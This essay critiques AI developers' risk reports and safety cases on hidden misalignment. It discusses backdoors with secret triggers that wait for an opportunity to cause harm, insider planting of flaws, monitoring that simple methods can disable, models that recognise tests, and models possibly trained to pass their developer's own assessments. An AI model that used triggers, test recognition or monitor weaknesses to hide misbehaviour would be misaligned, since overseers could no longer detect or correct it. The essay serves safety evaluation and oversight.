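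Anthropic separately groups misbehavior learned only in pretraining, which is harder to detect. It considers this misbehavior less severe because it sees no reason to expect it to be strategic, covert or consistent across contexts. Serious harm would require a rare misaligned action to coincide with a good opportunity to do damage, which Anthropic expects to be rare but possible.

That reasoning works better for accidents than for attacks. Suppose a flaw is active in one session in 10,000, and one session in 10,000 offers an opportunity for serious harm. If the two are independent, they coincide in one session in 100 million. But an attacker who knows a backdoor's secret trigger can wait for such an opportunity before using the trigger, so the chance of harm in that session is close to the chance that the backdoor works. The same problem can arise with an emergent flaw if the opportunity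 itself triggers it, for example if the model misbehaves whenever it gets access to a real bank account.

The August report includes a separate term for engineered misalignment. It argues that this risk is low because it would be difficult to plant a capable backdoor in Anthropic's training process without detection, and because people who could do it would be unlikely to want a catastrophe.

How hard it is to install a backdoor depends on the channel used and on what the backdoor has to do. A harmful backdoor may take far more poisoned documents than one that only produces gibberish, but an insider with access to the weights or training code would not need to poison any. To support the claim, Anthropic would have to show how its controls limit each channel.

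The argument about motives is more persuasive for some attackers than for others. Most insiders don't want to cause a catastrophe, but an intelligence service might plant a backdoor for espionage. thezvi objects that someone could introduce a flaw for one purpose and cause something much worse. For instance, a backdoor that turns off a model's refusals for one spy would also turn them off for anyone who learns the trigger phrase. The motive of the person who planted the flaw therefore limits the harm only while that person controls its use.

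Anthropic concludes that it can reasonably confine its detailed analysis to unintended misalignment because the engineered risk is low. This doesn't follow if the unintended risk is even lower. The report doesn't strictly define its ratings, so suppose "very low" means 1 in 10,000 and "low" means 1 in 1,000. If the unintended risk is very low and the engineered risk is low, the total is 11 in 10,000. Engineered misalignment accounts for about 91% of that, so the detailed analysis would cover only the remaining 9%. The commentary similarly says that the rating for engineered misalignment is enough by itself to prevent the overall rating from being "very low".

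### What outside reviewers can add

Some evidence in these reports is secret, so most readers cannot check it. For the pilot, Anthropic gave the unredacted text to its own Stress-Testing Team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company asked both whether the redactions were appropriate and edited the report after their reviews.

METR also reviewed the February Risk Report's section on the danger that AI could automate research and development. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support its claim that this risk is very low. METR reached this conclusion after seeing some non-public material. The finding doesn't establish that the risk is high, and it doesn't concern hidden flaws. But it shows that a reviewer can reject an argument without showing that its conclusion is false, which matters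 for flaws that nobody can demonstrate.

Reviewers can also attack a safeguard directly. According to thezvi, a METR staff member who tested Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This is only mildly reassuring, since the known ones were worse. Anthropic reports that some simple methods can disable the monitoring, though Mythos 5 and Model 2 did not mention them when asked to guess its most important weaknesses.

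Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has had the authority to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested one for the August report. Claude reviewed that report and raised the concern that Anthropic might be training its models to do well on the company's own assessments. A model's criticism can be useful, but a Claude model is a poor independent check on whether Claude models share a hidden flaw.

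External review is also valuable because a company can be wrong about whether its safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The February Risk Report appeared during that period, and Anthropic has since raised its February rating for the relevant risk. A reviewer who had asked for records of the filters running, rather than a description of how they should work, might have found the gap.

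### How much a second argument adds

In safety engineering, a "multi-legged argument" supports one claim with several lines of evidence. *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyzes a simplified case with one leg based on testing and another on verification, which checks the software against its specification. The second leg can add confidence, but it adds less when both legs share an assumption. Favorable evidence can even lower confidence if a result is so clean that it suggests the test is faulty.

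To see the effect of a shared assumption, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain flaw. If it does, there is a 90% chance that the model's behavior or written reasoning gives some sign of the flaw. Each leg is a different kind of check, with an 80% chance of revealing the flaw if there are such signs. Without them, every check comes out clean.

| Clean checks | P(flaw present) if the assessor treats the checks as independent | P(flaw present) with the shared assumption |
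|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 0 | Approaches 1.1% |

After two checks, most of the remaining doubt concerns the assumption, and more checks of the same kind cannot remove it. The 90% must also be the chance that signs exist in a model with the flaw, which may be much lower than the chance in models generally. The commentary on the August report makes this objection about models that recognize tests, because that recognition undermines an assessment far more if the model is dangerously misaligned. If the figure were 50% instead of 90%, two clean checks would leave a 5.5% chance of the flaw.

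In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic says that its evidence comes from several sources, "often independent". But it uses tests of covert capabilities in both of its main estimates: how likely the model is to attempt harm and how likely an attempt is to succeed. If those tests underestimate the model's ability to hide its actions, both estimates will be too low.

A narrow trigger makes the sources for the first estimate further dependent on one another. The alignment audit, trial use within the company and monitoring of training all rely on the model misbehaving while someone observes it. If the trigger never occurs in any of them, all three will find nothing whether or not the flaw exists. The record of earlier models has the same limitation. Tests of covert capabilities do not help if the flaw needs no concealment. The evaluation of training environments does not depend on the trigger,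 but it checks for bad incentives and would not find a backdoor planted in pretraining. So although these six sources each provide evidence against a broadly active dangerous goal, they may provide none against a pretraining backdoor with a random trigger.

Evidence gathered before release also depends on the model in use behaving like the one Anthropic examined. For the review before Model 2's internal release, most or all of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. A flaw could also appear or spread during use. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this is the most plausible way for consistently hostile behavior to arise in the near term, because a previously aligned model might adopt misaligned goals in some contexts. The post says that the Mythos Preview report addresses the problem reasonably but that other risk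 reports do not. Training records and inspection of the original model would not rule out such a change, so monitoring would have to detect it.

A better combination would use arguments that fail for different reasons. Controls on who can change the weights do not depend on detecting the model's intentions. A fixed limit on payments does not depend on a test containing the trigger, or on whether the flaw came from an attacker or ordinary training. If the same insider could defeat both, the safety case would still have to account for that risk, but it would no longer rest entirely on the absence of warning signs.

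Such a combination would also answer the criticism by Feakins, Habli and Morgan that frontier AI safety cases rely on developers finding nothing wrong. Anthropic's reports already answer it in part. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked training environments and fixed many problems before the model could learn from them. However, it did not measure how well this worked, and it knows that some faulty environments got through. Its claims about unknown misalignment still depend heavily on not having seen any.

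OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for training, published in September 2026, include more evidence about development. They cover review of the training data and write-once records, which could help support a claim about planted flaws. But OpenAI describes the guidelines as aspirational. These practices cannot lower a particular model's P(flaw present) until its developer shows that it followed them and how well they worked.
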